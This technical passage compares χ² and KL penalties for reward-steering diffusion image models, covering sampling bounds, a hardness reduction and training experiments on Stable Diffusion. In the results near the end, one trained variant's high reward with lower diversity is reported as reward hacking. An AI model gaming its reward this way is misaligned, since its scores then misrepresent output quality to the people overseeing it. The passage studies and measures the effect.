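The χ² target gives the worst output zero probability, which the KL target never does. The χ² weight still depends only on the reward, so outputs with equal reward keep their relative probabilities. The same is true for any penalty of the form E_p[f(ρ)] with a strictly convex f.

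The formula also shows how hard sampling is. Since τ is at least the average reward minus λ, no weight exceeds

1 + (highest reward − average reward)/λ.

Rejection sampling from p therefore needs at most about this many draws per accepted output, whereas the bound for KL was exponential. Ordinary samples are enough to estimate τ. For the MAX-CUT reward on any 100-vertex graph, sampling from the χ² target with λ = 1 takes at most about half a million draws per output.

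This does not solve MAX-CUT, because the χ² target hardly raises the probability of the best cuts. If only two of the 2^100 labellings are optimal, their combined probability is still below 10⁻²⁴ after steering. Similarly, the earlier one-in-a-billion output with reward 27.6 makes up 99.9% of the KL target at λ = 1 but only about 0.000003% of the χ² target. Raising its share to 99.9% under χ² requires lowering λ to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and rejection sampling then needs about a billion draws again.

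χ² steering can also be NP-hard when the reward is large enough. Multiply all the integers in a PARTITION instance by at least 2^(d/2) and keep the reward −(d+5)(w·x)². If solutions exist, the χ² target at λ = 1 produces nothing else, so the earlier reduction still works.

### Training with three kinds of weight

Li and colleagues use these weights to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the GenEval score as the reward. For each prompt, the current model generates 24 images, and the algorithm assigns each one a weight. It then adds noise to the images and trains the network to denoise toward those with weights above 1 and away from those with weights below 1.

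An exact update would also divide each weight by the average weight of all the images that the noisy state might become. That average is essentially the exponentiated value function. With only 24 samples in such a high dimension, the original image is practically the only one that the noisy state could become, so the estimated ratio is always 1 and the model learns nothing. Li and colleagues instead divide by the average weight of the 24 images. They prove that, apart from the error from using so few images, this keeps the average direction of each update and changes only its length.

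One experiment compared the exponential weight, the clipped linear weight from the χ² formula, and the unclipped linear weight used by earlier methods. Without clipping, some weights were negative on 87% of training steps. That run's score eventually fell 0.185 below its peak on a scale from 0 to 1, while the exponential version lost 0.046 and the clipped version 0.001. A correction that reduced random variation in the updates stabilized all three, and the clipped version then reached 0.983.

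These results support clipping the linear weight, but they are weaker evidence that χ² is better than KL. Each configuration ran once, and the unclipped version was extremely sensitive to small changes. Shifting its weights by a constant of only 0.0015 raised its final score from 0.718 to 0.941. Measuring the training error on the predicted clean image instead of the velocity, a choice unrelated to the penalty, also raised the reward from 0.442 to 0.693 at the same stage of training.

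The penalty in these experiments also measures distance from the current model, which changes with each update, so it limits the size of each step, not the final distance from the base model. If every update were exact, 100 exponential updates with λ = 1 would multiply the original p by exp(100r), the same as a single update with λ = 0.01. When Li and colleagues tied every update to the original model instead, the reward stayed below 0.25. Two versions with updates 100 times as strong reached rewards of 0.977 and 0.961, but then fell to zero.

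### Minimizing variance with the same target

Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, change the training loss but keep the KL target. At each denoising step, they consider the log of the ratio

(base probability of the next state) · exp(reward/λ) / (trained model's probability of the next state).

If the trained model matches the tilted distribution, this ratio is the same for every possible next state, so they train the model to minimize the variance of the ratio's logarithm. They prove that the minimum is the KL tilt of that step, and that when the samples come from the current model, the loss has the same gradient as ordinary KL training.

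The proof assumes a reward for every intermediate state, but real rewards apply only to finished images. One version of the method spreads the final reward evenly over the steps, and another uses the change in the predicted image's reward at each step. If these substitutes differ from the value function, the variance generally cannot reach zero, and the trained model may not match the KL target. The following results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with HPSv2. GRPO is the group-based reinforcement learning method that Flow-GRPO adapts.

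| Model | HPSv2 (training reward) | ImageReward | CLIP score | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.237 | 0.03 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.34 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| Variance, reward spread evenly | 0.272 | 0.34 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
| Variance, change in predicted reward | 0.282 | 0.50 | 0.262 | 0.292 |

The last version has the highest HPSv2 and ImageReward scores but the lowest diversity and CLIP score, which Ou and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. The two variance-based versions have the same kind of KL target, yet their diversity differs by 0.075. In the text-to-image comparison by Mammadov and colleagues, the transport method and Adjoint Matching differ by only 0.007, despite their different penalties.
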